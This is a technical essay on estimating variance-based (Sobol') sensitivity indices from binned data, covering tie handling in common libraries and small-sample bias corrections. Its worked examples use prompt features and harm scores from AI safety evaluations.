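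Suppose a team has twelve prompts, each with a classifier's rating of how sensitive the topic is (from 0 to 1) and a harm score for the answer. Sorting by rating and cutting the list into three equal bins gives this:

| Bin | Ratings | Harm scores | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 to 0.24 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.63 to 0.95 | 4, 8, 6, 6 | 6 | 2.67 |

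The calculation has six steps:

1. Choose the bin edges. For an equiprobable partition these are quantiles of the feature, here the points that cut off the lowest third and the lowest two thirds.
2. Assign each record to the bin that contains its feature value.
3. Compute the variance of the outputs in each bin, dividing the sum of squares by the number of records minus one.
4. Average these variances, weighting each bin by its share of the records. Here the shares are equal and the average is 1.33.
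5. Divide by the variance of all the outputs, which is 5.70. The result, 0.23, estimates the share of variance that the feature leaves unexplained.
6. Subtract from 1 to get the index, 0.77.

With H equiprobable bins, N records and a sample variance s_k² in bin k, the formula is

Ŝ_i = 1 − (1/H) Σ s_k² / s²

where s² is the sample variance of all the outputs. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, by Teresa Portone and four colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, replaces the equal weights with each bin's actual share of the data:

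Ŝ_i = 1 − Σ (n_k/N) s_k² / s²

Here n_k is the number of records in bin k. Weighting each bin by its share of the records lets the analyst put the edges anywhere. A bin with 2% of the records gets a weight of 2%, whereas the first formula would give it the same weight as a bin with 40%. Portone and colleagues say that analysts have used the equal-weight form until now. That is a little unfair to Plischke and colleagues, whose version of the correlation ratio already weights each class by its count.

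Their version works from the bin averages instead of the variances inside the bins:

Ŝ_i = Σ n_k (ȳ_k − ȳ)² / Σ (y_j − ȳ)²

where ȳ_k is the average output in bin k, ȳ is the overall average and y_j is the output in record j. This is a plug-in estimator, because it uses sample averages with no correction for the number of records behind them. For the twelve prompts it gives 50.67/62.67 = 0.81, against 0.77 from the first calculation.

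The gap comes entirely from dividing by the number of records minus one. That correction enlarges a variance by the factor n/(n − 1), which is 4/3 for a bin of four and only 12/11 for all twelve records. The within-bin variance therefore grows more than the total, and the index falls. Portone and colleagues make a sign error at this point in an appendix and conclude that the correction raises the estimate for a feature with no effect, when it lowers the estimate by about (H − 1)/N. The two versions agree closely with thousands of records and ten bins, but not with few records and many bins.

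### One pass through the data

Portone and colleagues wanted indices for the weights of neural networks running on analog hardware, where each weight has a small random error. One of their networks has 174,128 weights, and they drew 750,000 random versions of it. Storing all of them would take about a terabyte, so they needed a method that reads each batch of records once and discards it.

Their algorithm sets the bin edges from a first small sample and never moves them. The outermost bins extend to infinity, so that later records outside the initial range still have somewhere to go. For each bin the program keeps only the count, the average and the sum of squared deviations from the average. When a new batch arrives, it combines the old figures (subscript 1) with those of the batch (subscript 2):

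n = n_1 + n_2

average = average_1 + (n_2/n) × δ

sum of squares = SS_1 + SS_2 + (n_1 n_2/n) × δ²

where δ is the new batch's average minus the old one. Suppose the scores in the first bin above arrive in two pairs, 1 and 0, then 2 and 1. The averages are 0.5 and 1.5, each pair has a sum of squares of 0.5, and δ is 1. The combined sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + (2 × 2/4) × 1 = 2, exactly what all four scores give together. At the end the program divides each sum by the count minus one and applies the general formula. That formula is needed here because edges based on a small first sample rarely leave equal numbers in the bins.

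In tests with 50, 100 and 200 bins, Portone and colleagues found that setting the bin edges from as few as two initial records per bin gave indices about as accurate as using much larger initial samples. Speed depends on the batch size. On a smaller network with 10,696 weights and 50,000 samples, processing everything at once took 66 seconds on a laptop. Using batches of 1,000 or more took at most about twice as long, and batches of 5,000 took the same time.

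The one-pass version could be useful to a company that has to delete users' conversations soon after scoring them. With ten features and 50 bins each, it would keep 1,500 numbers and no text, but the company couldn't change the bins afterwards. Few safety teams will need it to save memory, since a million prompts with ten numerical features take up only about 80 megabytes. As records accumulate, the estimate converges to the index of the binned feature, which is lower than S_i if outputs vary systematically within a bin.

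### How many bins

In *A Model-Free, Partition-Based Approach to Estimating Sobol' Indices from Existing Datasets*, Zhang and Chen (2025) analyse how the number of bins affects two opposing errors in the plug-in estimator.

The first is partition bias. If the conditional mean rises across a bin, pooling its records counts that rise as unexplained variance, and the index comes out too low. For a feature that is uniform between 0 and 1 and has a linear effect, the feature's variance is 1/12 overall and 1/(12H²) within a bin of width 1/H. Binning therefore loses a fraction 1/H² of the index, which is a quarter with two bins, 4% with five and 1% with ten. Zhang and Chen show that the loss is at most of order 1/H² for any conditional mean whose slope is bounded.

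The second is small-sample bias. The average of a bin with few records varies by chance, and the plug-in estimator counts that variation as an effect of the feature. With N/H records per bin, the chance variance of each average is the unexplained variance divided by N/H, which raises the index by about (1 − S_i)·H/N.

For a straight-line effect and 500 records, the two errors together give roughly these average estimates:

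| Number of bins | True index 0 | True index 0.1 | True index 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

With 100 bins, a feature with no effect appears to explain a fifth of the variance. If every feature has the same number of bins, the ranking tends to stay correct, because the inflation only narrows the gaps between indices. But prompt features differ in how many bins they allow. A yes/no feature can have only two, so a true index of 0.05 would be estimated at about 0.05. A continuous feature with no effect, split into 50 bins, would get 0.10 and rank above it.

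Setting the two errors equal gives c_3·H/N = c_4/H², where c_3 and c_4 are constants for the feature. H should therefore grow in proportion to N^(1/3), so with eight times as many records, the number of bins should double. Other researchers had already recommended this rate on heuristic and empirical grounds, and Zhang and Chen give a proof. When H grows at this rate, the mean squared error of the index shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the usual rate for an average.

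The rate doesn't determine the constants, which depend on the index itself. In the straight-line example, the errors cancel when H³ = N·S_i/(1 − S_i). With 500 records, this means about 4 bins for an index of 0.1, 8 for 0.5 and 17 for 0.9. Important features need more bins than unimportant ones, so using a single number for the whole dataset is a compromise. In large datasets, though, that number doesn't have to be chosen very precisely. By Zhang and Chen's bound, the error still shrinks like 1/N for any H that grows at a rate between N^(1/4) and N^(1/2), which suggests about 10 to 100 bins for 10,000 records.

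Published rules of thumb vary much more than that. Plischke and colleagues found that using more than 50 classes made a negligible difference to accuracy. *Simple binning algorithm and SimDec visualization for comprehensive sensitivity analysis* (2023) gives a formula that depends on the number of inputs and records. For ten inputs, it sets 10 bins at both 1,000 and 10,000 records, and 99 at 100,000. Beyond that, the number of bins grows in proportion to N, much faster than the cube root. It's also hard to see why the number of inputs should matter, since each first-order index uses only one.

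The version with corrected variances removes nearly all of the upward bias, so extra bins mainly add noise. Portone and colleagues saw this in the smaller of their two networks, where the near-zero indices were more scattered with 100 bins than with 50, while the largest ones stayed the same. The case for keeping H as low as N^(1/3) is therefore weaker for their estimator than for the plug-in one. Each bin still needs at least two records to have a sample variance.

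### Letting the data choose

Since the best H depends on the unknown index, Zhang and Chen estimate it from the data by bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets of the same size from the records with replacement. For each feature, the procedure is:

1. Pick a few candidate values of H. They use 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50.
2. For each candidate, draw 500 bootstrap datasets and compute in each the quantity that H affects, the average of the squared bin means with each bin weighted by its number of records.
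3. Fit the averages of these results to the formula c_5 + c_3·H/N + c_4/H², which separates the two kinds of bias from the constant c_5.
4. Fit their variances to c_1/N − c_2/(N·H).
5. Choose the H between 2 and N/2 that minimises the squared bias plus the variance according to the fitted formulas, and round it to a whole number.

They tried this 100 times on each of two standard test functions, with 500 records. On the first function, the chosen numbers of bins gave errors comparable to the best achievable for all three inputs. On the second, most choices did as well, but a few for the least important input led to much larger errors. A team with twenty prompt features would expect some such failures, and plotting each index against H is an easy way to notice them.

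### Tests against other estimators

The first test function, the Ishigami function, has three inputs that are uniform between −π and π:

Y = sin X1 + 7 sin² X2 + 0.1·X3⁴·sin X1

Its first-order indices are 0.313, 0.442 and 0. The second, the g-function, multiplies three terms of one input each, and its indices are 0.048, 0.190 and 0.759. Zhang and Chen simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 records from each function. They compared the plug-in estimator with two others that also work from existing data, one that pairs each record with its neighbours in rank order and one that uses its nearest neighbours. The mean squared errors, in units of 10⁻⁴, were:

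| Index | True value | Bins | Nearest neighbours | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami, X1 | 0.313 | 7.97 | 8.93 | 10.9 |
| Ishigami, X2 | 0.442 | 10.9 | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| Ishigami, X3 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.89 | 4.54 |
| g-function, X1 | 0.048 | 2.94 | 264 | 77.2 |
| g-function, X2 | 0.190 | 8.44 | 253 | 109 |
| g-function, X3 | 0.759 | 2.23 | 106 | 215 |

Binning has the lowest error in every row, but the size of its advantage varies. For the first Ishigami input, the typical errors (the square roots) are 0.028, 0.030 and 0.033, a difference that would seldom change a ranking. For the first g-function input, they are 0.017, 0.162 and 0.088, and the last two are larger than the index itself. Part of that gap may have little to do with binning. The g-function's output averages 1 with a standard deviation of only about 0.13, and estimators that multiply raw outputs can lose precision when the mean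 is this large relative to the spread, for the same reason that pick-freeze does with small indices. Subtracting the average output first might help them considerably.

Zhang and Chen used the setting for each competing method that gave the lowest error against the known answer, so poor tuning does not explain those methods' results. Settings can't be chosen this way with real data, because the true answer is unknown.

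For the third Ishigami input, the binned estimate has a bias of 0.002, which is what the plug-in formula gives for a useless feature in two bins (1/500). Two bins are ideal for a feature with no first-order effect but can give very wrong estimates for others. X2 has the largest index of the three inputs, but its effect is symmetric around zero. Cutting its range in the middle produces two bins with the same average output, so the estimated index is close to 0 instead of 0.442. If an analyst uses very few bins and a feature looks unimportant, the choice of bins may be the reason.

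Zhang and Chen also assume that the inputs are independent and uniform over a continuous range, and that the conditional mean never changes faster than some fixed rate. All six test inputs are uniform. Replacing the values of a continuous feature with their ranks makes it uniform and leaves the index unchanged, but the second assumption may then fail. If the longest tenth of prompts runs from 2,000 to 50,000 characters, one of ten equiprobable bins must cover that whole range, and any change in the model's behaviour within it counts as unexplained variance. Many prompt features don't have a continuous range. If 70% of prompts have no earlier turns, for example, no bin edges can divide those prompts into bins that each hold a tenth of the data.

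## Why equal-probability bins go wrong on repeated values

Because so many prompts have zero earlier turns, several quantile edges fall on the same value. This leaves some bins empty, while others pool values that should be separate. The resulting error in the index depends on which values share a bin, and the law of total variance gives its exact size.

### The variance hidden inside a bin

Take one bin, A_k, of a feature X_i. The outputs in it vary for two reasons. Prompts with the same feature value get different scores, and the average score may differ from one value in the bin to the next. In symbols,

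Var(Y | X_i in A_k) = E[Var(Y | X_i) | X_i in A_k] + Var(E[Y | X_i] | X_i in A_k)

Only the first term on the right belongs in the index, because it is the variance that remains once the feature is known. The binned estimator uses the whole left-hand side, so it also treats the second term as unexplained variance. Let P_k be the share of prompts in bin k. Weighting each bin by P_k, adding up, dividing by Var(Y) and subtracting from 1 gives the number that the estimate approaches as records accumulate:

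binned index = S_i − Σ P_k · Var(E[Y | X_i] | X_i in A_k) / Var(Y)

The sum, divided by Var(Y), is the partition bias. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone et al.) uses the same identity to explain the errors in its experiments. The identity does not include the number of records, so a larger dataset with the same bins has the same bias.

A bin that holds a single feature value adds nothing to the bias, even if it contains most of the data. A bin of several values also adds nothing if they all have the same conditional mean. The bias comes mainly from bins that hold a fair share of the prompts and in which the conditional mean varies a lot.

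The bias can only lower the index, since variances and probabilities are never negative. Bins defined by feature values can therefore hide an effect but, with unlimited data, cannot produce a false one. Portone and colleagues prove that a feature with a true index of zero keeps an index of zero under any fixed partition. If every value of the feature has the same conditional mean, every bin has that mean too, so the variance between bins is zero. With limited data, small-sample bias can still push the estimate above zero.

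In a large dataset, if two ways of binning the same feature by its values give clearly different indices, the higher one is closer to the true value, because neither can be above it.

### Four bins and a reversed ranking

In the three-feature example, the conditional means for zero, one and four earlier turns are 2, 3 and 8, and the true index of X1 is 0.558. To make four equiprobable bins, an analyst places the edges at the values that cut off the lowest 25%, 50% and 75% of prompts. These edges are 0, 0 and 1, because 70% of prompts have the value 0 and another 20% have the value 1.

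The result now depends on a convention that few analysts think about, namely which bin receives a value that lies exactly on an edge. Left-closed bins include their lower edge and exclude their upper one. With the outermost bins extended to infinity, they come out as follows:

| Bin | Values it contains | Share of prompts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | none | 0 | – |
| From 0 to just below 0 | none | 0 | – |
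| From 0 to just below 1 | 0 | 70% | 2 |
| 1 and above | 1 and 4 | 30% | 4.67 |

Only two of the four bins contain any prompts, and the last bin pools prompts that average 3 with half as many that average 8. The variance of the conditional mean inside that bin is therefore ⅔ × ⅓ × 5² = 5.56. Because the bin holds 30% of prompts, the numerator of the index falls by 0.3 × 5.56 = 1.67, from 3.16 to 1.49, and the index falls from 0.558 to 0.264.

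The index of X2, the yes/no feature, stays at 0.398 because its bin edges, also 0, 0 and 1, still separate its only two values. The ranking of the two features has reversed, so a team that could hold only one feature constant would choose X2, although capping the number of turns would remove more of the variance. Collecting a million more records would not correct the ranking, but it would make the team more confident in it.

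Right-closed bins include their upper edge instead. With the same three edges, 0 then falls in the first bin, 1 in the third and 4 in the last, and the index is exactly 0.558.

The analyst can also do without edges by sorting the records by the feature and cutting the list into four groups of equal size, with tied records in random order. For every 100 records, the first two groups get 25 zeros each. The third gets 20 zeros and 5 ones, with an average score of 2.2, and the last gets 15 ones and 10 fours, with an average of 5. The variance of the four averages is 1.62 and the index is 0.286, so X1 still ranks below X2. Chance alone decides where each tied record goes, so this method can't create an effect either, but it mixes values that a sensible partition would keep apart.

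The long-run index of X1 for other numbers of bins shows how irregular the bias can be:

| Number of bins | Left-closed | Right-closed | Equal groups, ties split at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.264 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.264 | 0.226 |
| 4 | 0.264 | 0.558 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.264 | 0.558 | 0.329 |
| 10 | 0.264 | 0.558 | 0.558 |
| 11 | 0.558 | 0.558 | 0.519 |

With two left-closed bins, the only edge is 0, so every prompt falls in the upper bin and the most important feature gets an index of zero. The equal groups give the exact index with ten bins because their boundaries fall where the value changes, at 70% and 90%. With eleven bins, the boundaries no longer match those changes, and the estimate is worse.

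Left-closed bins group prompts with one and four earlier turns together unless there are more than ten bins. With H bins, the highest edge cuts off the top 1/H of prompts, and the highest value gets its own bin only if that edge reaches it. The value must therefore occur in more than 1/H of prompts, and four earlier turns occurs in a tenth of them. With exactly ten bins, the edge falls on the boundary between the two values, so in a real dataset the estimate would be near 0.558 if slightly more than 10% of the records had four earlier turns and near 0.264 if slightly fewer did.

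The error is worse for rare yes/no features. If 2% of prompts contain a feature coded as 1, it takes more than 50 left-closed equiprobable bins to separate them from the rest. With fewer bins, every edge is 0 and the estimated index is exactly zero, however strongly the feature affects the score. If the records were instead sorted into ten groups of equal size, prompts with the feature would make up a fifth of the top group, and the estimated index would be about 18% of its true value. Rare features already tend to account for a small share of variance, and this error makes their estimated share even smaller.

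Right-closed bins fix the problem only for some data. They do well on X1 because its highest value is the rare one with the large effect, a pattern common in counts such as the number of earlier turns. If the analyst instead codes the same rare feature as 0 for present and 1 for absent, right-closed bins put all the values in one bin unless there are at least 50 bins.

### Ties and duplicate edges in common software

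Analysts rarely write this code themselves, so the handling of ties usually depends on the library they pick.

The "delta" routine in SALib, a Python library for sensitivity analysis, estimates first-order indices from existing records. The SALib documentation lists it as compatible with all samplers. The routine ranks the records by the feature using SciPy's "ordinal" method, which gives tied values different ranks in the order they occur. For example, the values 0, 2, 3 and 2 get the ranks 1, 2, 4 and 3. The routine then splits the ranks into groups of equal size, rather than using bin edges, and computes the plug-in estimate from the group averages.

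The code sets the number of groups with a formula that gives 6 for 1,000 records, 22 for 10,000, and never more than 48. The current version first draws rows at random with replacement, so ties are in random order. For X1, six groups give a long-run index of 0.377 and 22 groups give 0.524. The 0.377 is slightly below X2's 0.398, and with 1,000 records sampling variation could rank either feature first.

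SALib also lets users specify bin edges for each feature, but the code applies them only when it resamples data for the delta index, the sensitivity measure the routine is named after. It still computes the first-order Sobol' index from the equal groups, so a user who enters one bin per value would get the same S_i as before, with no warning.

The data-analysis library pandas is safer by default, because its quantile-binning function, qcut, stops with an error if two edges coincide. The problem arises if the user tells it to drop the duplicates instead. For X1 and four bins, the edges, including the minimum and maximum, are 0, 0, 0, 1, 4, and dropping duplicates leaves 0, 1, 4. Each bin includes its right edge, and the lowest also includes the minimum, so qcut makes one bin for values from 0 to 1 and another for values above 1. This pools prompts with no earlier turns and prompts with one.

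Pooling no turns with one turn lowers the index only slightly, to 0.531, because the average scores for the two values differ by only a point. These values cover 90% of prompts, while 1 and 4 cover 30%, yet pooling 1 and 4 lowers the index almost eleven times as much. The number of records in a mixed bin is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error. If the jump in harm had come between no turns and one turn, the default convention in pandas would have been the worse one.

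Portone and colleagues sort their records with SciPy's binned_statistic function. According to the SciPy documentation, each bin includes its left edge but not its right, except the last, which includes both. In the copy of the source code in Lysator's *binned statistic*, the function stops with an error if two edges are equal. If the analyst deletes the repeated edge and runs it again, it pools 1 and 4, and the index is 0.264.

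Passing the distinct values 0, 1 and 4 as edges does not fix the problem, because three edges make only two bins. The last bin runs from 1 to 4 inclusive, so the result is again 0.264.

An error message is the best of these outcomes because it forces someone to look at the feature. But a script that loops over thirty features will probably include the option to drop duplicates so that it keeps running, and then no error appears. Ties can also be a problem for estimators that don't use bins. In the documentation for an R function that implements the estimator that pairs records by rank, Da Veiga warns that the algorithm does not account for ties.

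### False effects from the order of the file

An older version of SALib, kept in Fedora's package archive, computes the index from the records as stored, so it assigns tied records to groups by their position in the file. This is worse than splitting ties at random, because position in a file is often related to the output.

Suppose the team first ran all the prompts without X2, then all the prompts with it, and saved them in that order. X3 has a true first-order index of zero. Sorting by X3 puts the prompts without it first but leaves them in file order, so those without X2 come before those with it. The same happens among the prompts that have X3. Cutting the list into four equal groups gives this:

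| Group | X3 | X2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 1.8 |
| 2 | no | yes | 3.8 |
| 3 | yes | no | 0.8 |
| 4 | yes | yes | 4.8 |

The variance of these averages is 2.5, so the estimated index of X3 is 2.5/5.66 = 0.442. X3 has no first-order effect, yet it now ranks above X2. The groups separate the prompts by X2 as well as by X3, so the estimate for X3 includes the 0.398 due to X2 and the 0.044 due to the interaction between X2 and X3. With 4,000 records, the old code would use 16 groups and give about the same estimate.

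The earlier guarantee does not apply because the feature value no longer determines which group a record joins. In the extreme case, if a team sorted its file by harm score to read the worst answers first, the old code could assign an index close to 1 to any feature with few values, including one with the same value in every record.

The old code would report an index of 0.442 with a narrow confidence interval around it, so the interval would not reveal the mistake. The code calculates the interval by resampling rows at random many times and measuring how much the index varies. Resampling destroys the file order that causes the false effect, so the effect is absent from every resampled dataset and the index hardly varies.

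Safety datasets are especially likely to have a meaningful order because people assemble them from several sources, store them by harm category, and append new runs to old ones. Shuffling the rows before the analysis removes the false effect. If an index changes substantially after a shuffle, the software is probably splitting ties by position. Shuffling does not remove partition bias, so the index for X1 would still be 0.286 with four groups.

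### Experiments with normal and spiked inputs

Portone and colleagues encountered repeated values in their analog chips. Conductance can't be negative, so the chip represents each neural-network weight as the difference between two positive conductances. Both have a minimum value, and when both are at that minimum, the difference is exactly zero. Many weights therefore have a continuous distribution with a spike at zero, which statisticians call spike-and-slab. The number of sensitive terms in a prompt might have a similar distribution, with many zeros and a spread of other values, though a count has no continuous part.

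Their test function is a polynomial of two inputs:

Y = a·X1 + b·X2² + c·X1·X2

They add a third input that does not appear in the formula, to check how the estimators behave when the true index is zero. All three inputs have the same distribution, either uniform, normal or spike-and-slab. In the spike-and-slab case, each input is zero half the time and otherwise comes from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. For each distribution, they simulate 100 datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records, and compare 50 equiprobable bins with 50 equidistant ones.

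| Distribution | a, b, c | True S1 | True S2 | Equiprobable estimate of S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 1, 1, 10 | 0.448 | 0.449 | As accurate as equidistant |
| Normal | 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Too low, even with 100,000 records |
| Spike-and-slab | 1, 1, 1 | 0.21 | 0.72 | Too low, even with 100,000 records |

With uniform inputs, the result was inevitable because bins of equal width also hold equal shares of the data. The normal inputs are more informative. They have no repeated values, so ties can't cause the bias there.

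The cause is the width of the outermost bins. Each equiprobable bin holds 2% of the data, and the top 2% of a normal distribution stretches from about 2.05 standard deviations to the largest value in the sample. For X2, the conditional mean is the square of the input plus a constant, and the square rises steeply in this range, from 4.2 at 2.05 to 12.3 at 3.5. Pooling these records in one bin hides a lot of variation in the conditional mean.

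For normal inputs, the partition bias formula shows that 50 equiprobable bins lower S2 by about 0.034, from 0.50 to 0.466. The two outermost bins account for 0.032 of that loss. The same bins lower the index of X1, which has a linear effect, by only about 0.001. Fifty bins of equal width between −4 and 4 would lower S2 by about 0.002.

To find where the error came from, Portone and colleagues compared the estimated and exact variances bin by bin. With both partitions, the estimates were badly wrong at the edges of the range. An equidistant bin at the edge contains very few records, so its error gets very little weight, while the error in an equiprobable bin always gets a weight of 2%.

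Adding more bins would reduce the loss slowly and make each bin noisier. With 100 equiprobable bins, the loss in S2 is still about 0.018, roughly half of what it was. Zhang and Chen's faster rate, at which doubling the number of bins cuts the loss to a quarter, requires a bounded slope on the scale of ranks. A squared normal input violates that condition in the tails.

A bias of 0.034 alone would seldom change the ranking of prompt features. It matters in a large dataset because the random error becomes smaller than the bias, so a confidence interval from 100,000 records could exclude the true value.

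In the spike-and-slab test, quantiles placed more than one edge at zero, where 25 of the 49 inner edges should theoretically fall. These duplicate edges, described above, caused numerical errors. Portone and colleagues therefore took the edges from a kernel density estimate, which replaces every record with a small bell curve and sums the curves. The smoothing spreads the spike over a short interval, which makes the edges distinct and lets the calculation proceed. As they acknowledge, the bins are no longer equiprobable, because all the exact zeros still fall into a single bin.

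This makes the experiment weaker evidence about repeated values than it first appears. A spike by itself causes no partition bias, since a single value has a single conditional mean. The wide top bin is again the likely cause of the low S2. If that bin held exactly 2% of the values, it alone would lower the index by about 0.018. The test shows that repeated values can break the usual way of choosing edges, and that equiprobable bins do poorly in steep tails. It doesn't measure what happens when a bin pools two common values with different means.

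Portone and colleagues did not test any purely discrete inputs, so the reasons to expect problems with prompt features come from the formula and from worked examples such as X1. Their smoothing would not fix the X1 example. With 1,000 records and bell-curve widths set by Scott's rule, a common default, the three bin edges for X1 fall at about −0.11, 0.17 and 0.81. The values 1 and 4 are both above the last edge, so they share a bin and the index is again 0.264.

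Four equidistant bins between 0 and 4 separate the three values if the bins are left-closed, and they give the correct 0.558. But they are sensitive to outliers. Adding one conversation with 400 earlier turns makes each bin 100 turns wide, which puts 0, 1 and 4 together in the first bin.

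## Estimators that suit discrete features

When a feature has a few repeated values, the analyst can group the records by value instead of choosing bin edges. This gives one bin for each number of earlier turns, each persona or each language. Because every bin holds a single value, there is no partition bias, and the estimated index of X1 approaches the correct 0.558 as the number of records grows. Grouping by value also works for unordered categories, because no bin combines two categories.

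In pandas this takes a single groupby on the feature's column. If the software requires bin edges, the analyst can put them halfway between the values, such as at −0.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5 for X1.

### Eta-squared and its small-sample bias

With one bin per value, the estimate becomes a one-way analysis of variance, which most statistics packages can run. It splits the squared deviations of the outputs into a sum between the groups and a sum within them:

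SS_total = SS_between + SS_within

The plug-in estimate of S_i is SS_between/SS_total, which statisticians call eta-squared (η²), the square of Pearson's correlation ratio. The link to ANOVA extends beyond single features, because Sobol' indices are sums of variance components from an ANOVA decomposition (*Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, 2012).

Removing the partition bias leaves the small-sample bias, which can be large when a feature has many values. A tiny example shows where it comes from. Four prompts have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two of them, picked at random, have a yes/no feature that does nothing. The feature can split the scores in three equally likely ways:

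| Split | η² | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3, 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1, 3 and 2, 4 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1, 4 and 2, 3 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0 |

The feature has no effect, yet η² averages a third. In general, a useless feature with K values in N records gets an average η² of exactly

(K − 1)/(N − 1)

and this holds for any distribution of outputs and any group sizes. For 50 prompt templates spread over 200 prompts it is 49/199 = 0.246, enough to outrank a yes/no feature that really explains 20% of the variance.

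The bias is also present when the feature matters. If templates explain 10% of the variance and each has four prompts, chance adds an average of a quarter of the other 90% to the variance of the template averages. That variance is then on average 0.10 + 0.90/4 = 0.325 of the total, more than three times the true share.

### The epsilon-squared correction

The last column of the table above contains epsilon-squared (ε²), which divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom:

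ε² = 1 − [SS_within/(N − K)] / [SS_total/(N − 1)]

Writing b for (K − 1)/(N − 1), the same quantity is

ε² = (η² − b)/(1 − b)

The second form shows that the correction subtracts the average η² of a useless feature, then rescales so that a feature that explains all the variance in the output still gets 1. For a useless feature, ε² therefore averages exactly zero. For the 50 templates, an η² of 0.35 becomes 0.104/0.754 = 0.14. ε² equals the adjusted R² from a regression of the output on one yes/no variable per value of the feature.

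Epsilon-squared removes the bias but leaves the noise. With normally distributed outputs, the estimate for 50 useless templates over 200 prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.057, so a value of 0.1 would not be surprising. About half of the estimates for useless features are negative. Replacing those with zero brings back some of the upward bias, about 0.02 in this case.

*Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* warns against confusing this ε² with "ordinal epsilon-squared", which comes from the Kruskal–Wallis test, a version of ANOVA that uses the ranks of the outputs. Ordinal epsilon-squared is the test statistic divided by N − 1, which equals η² computed on ranks. It has no bias correction, so the 50 useless templates would again average 0.246.

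The correction assumes that the records are independent draws, and prompt datasets often violate this in one of two ways.

Repeated runs are the more serious problem. Suppose a team runs each of the 200 prompts 20 times and enters all 4,000 answers as separate rows. If the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the rows contain little more information than 200 records. η² for the useless templates is still about 0.25, but the formula subtracts only 49/3,999 = 0.012 from it. The team can avoid this by averaging each prompt's runs first, so that N is the number of prompts.

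In a complete design, the correction overcorrects. For example, the four combinations of X2 and X3 for prompts with no earlier turns have scores of 1 and 3 without X3, and 0 and 4 with it. Both averages are 2, so η² is 0, which is right because the four prompts are the whole population and there is no chance variation to remove. Epsilon-squared gives −0.5. The prompts that Lauziere and colleagues assembled are also a complete design, with all 8,192 combinations, but with so many prompts the correction hardly matters. Designs that only partly balance the other inputs fall in between. Zhang and Chen study nested simulation, which draws several runs for each value of an input. They find that Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the inputs evenly over their ranges, undermines the bias correction in their estimators unless the number of runs per group grows with the total.

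A team that can still plan its runs can choose between more templates and more prompts per template. For templates drawn at random from a large set, Zhang and Chen derive the split that minimises the mean squared error of the uncorrected variance estimator. With 200 runs, a true index of 0.1 and normally distributed template means, their formula gives about 8 templates with 25 prompts each. Eight is a small sample of templates, but using more would leave fewer prompts for each and increase the bias. They show that even with the best split, the estimator's mean squared error shrinks only as T^(−2/3), where T is the number of runs. One of their corrected estimators, which takes the overall mean from a separate preliminary sample, achieves the usual rate of 1/T.

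### The direction of the correction

Portone and colleagues also use corrected variances inside each bin. When all the bins have the same number of records, their estimator equals ε². Lemma A.7 in their appendix has a sign error, so anyone who relied on it would adjust the estimates in the wrong direction.

The lemma compares the plug-in estimator with the corrected one. For a bin with a share P of the records, replacing the plain variances with corrected ones multiplies the bin's contribution to the unexplained share by

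(N − 1)/N × NP/(NP − 1)

The first factor comes from the total variance and the second from the bin. The product simplifies to (NP − P)/(NP − 1), which equals

1 + (1 − P)/(NP − 1)

The printed lemma has a minus sign where it should have a plus. With four records in two bins of two, N is 4 and P is ½, so the first expression is (3/4) × 2 = 1.5, but the printed formula gives 0.5. In the second row of the four-prompt table, η² is 0.2, so the unexplained share is 0.8 and the estimate is 1 − 1.5 × 0.8 = −0.2. A direct calculation gives the same result, since each bin has a variance of 2, the total variance is 5/3, and 1 − 2/(5/3) = −0.2. The printed formula would give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

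Their experiments agree with the corrected sign. For a useless feature with M equiprobable bins, an upward shift would double the plug-in estimator's excess to about 2(M − 1)/N, with a standard deviation of about √(2(M − 1))/N. With 50 bins, the average would be about ten standard deviations above zero, whatever the number of records, and negative estimates would almost never occur. Yet in the smaller of their two networks, with 50 bins, many of the estimates cluster around zero on both sides. The mistake is in the theory and does not affect the estimator, so a team that uses it should not subtract anything further.

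### Values that occur only once

A feature value with only one record has no sample variance, because the formula divides zero by zero. Pandas returns a missing value and skips it by default when summing, which has the same effect as setting the variance to zero. The record's output then counts as fully explained by the feature.

Suppose 10 of the 50 templates have 16 records each and the other 40 have one each. If the templates have no effect, the estimator that weights each bin's variance by its share of the records averages 1 − 160/200 = 0.20, because the 40 templates with one record contribute no unexplained variance. Epsilon-squared still averages zero. Each template with one record adds 1 to both N and K, so N − K doesn't change, and the estimate of the unexplained variance comes entirely from templates with more than one record.

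That is reasonable if outputs vary about as much within the rare templates as within the common ones. If they don't, ε² can be inaccurate even when every value has at least two records, because it weights each group by n_v − 1 instead of n_v, the number of records with value v. Suppose ten templates have 16 prompts each and an output variance of 1, and 20 templates have two prompts each and a variance of 4. The true average variance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, but ε² uses (150 × 1 + 20 × 4)/170 = 1.35, which makes the index too high. Unequal variances are normal with yes/no harm labels, because the variance p(1 − p) depends on the rate of harm p. When every value has at least two records, weighting the corrected variances by n_v/N is safer.

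Dropping the single records is simple but changes the mix of prompts, and the rare templates may be the adversarial ones. The other option is to merge them. If the category is unordered, the grouping should be based on something known before anyone looked at the scores, such as the source of the template. A single "other" group is easier, but it hides any differences among its members, so the index describes a coarser feature than the original.

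If every template occurs exactly once, K equals N and ε² is also zero divided by zero. The data then contain no information about how outputs vary within a template, so no estimator can recover that variation. The team needs to repeat templates or use a coarser feature, such as template family.

### Counts with a long tail
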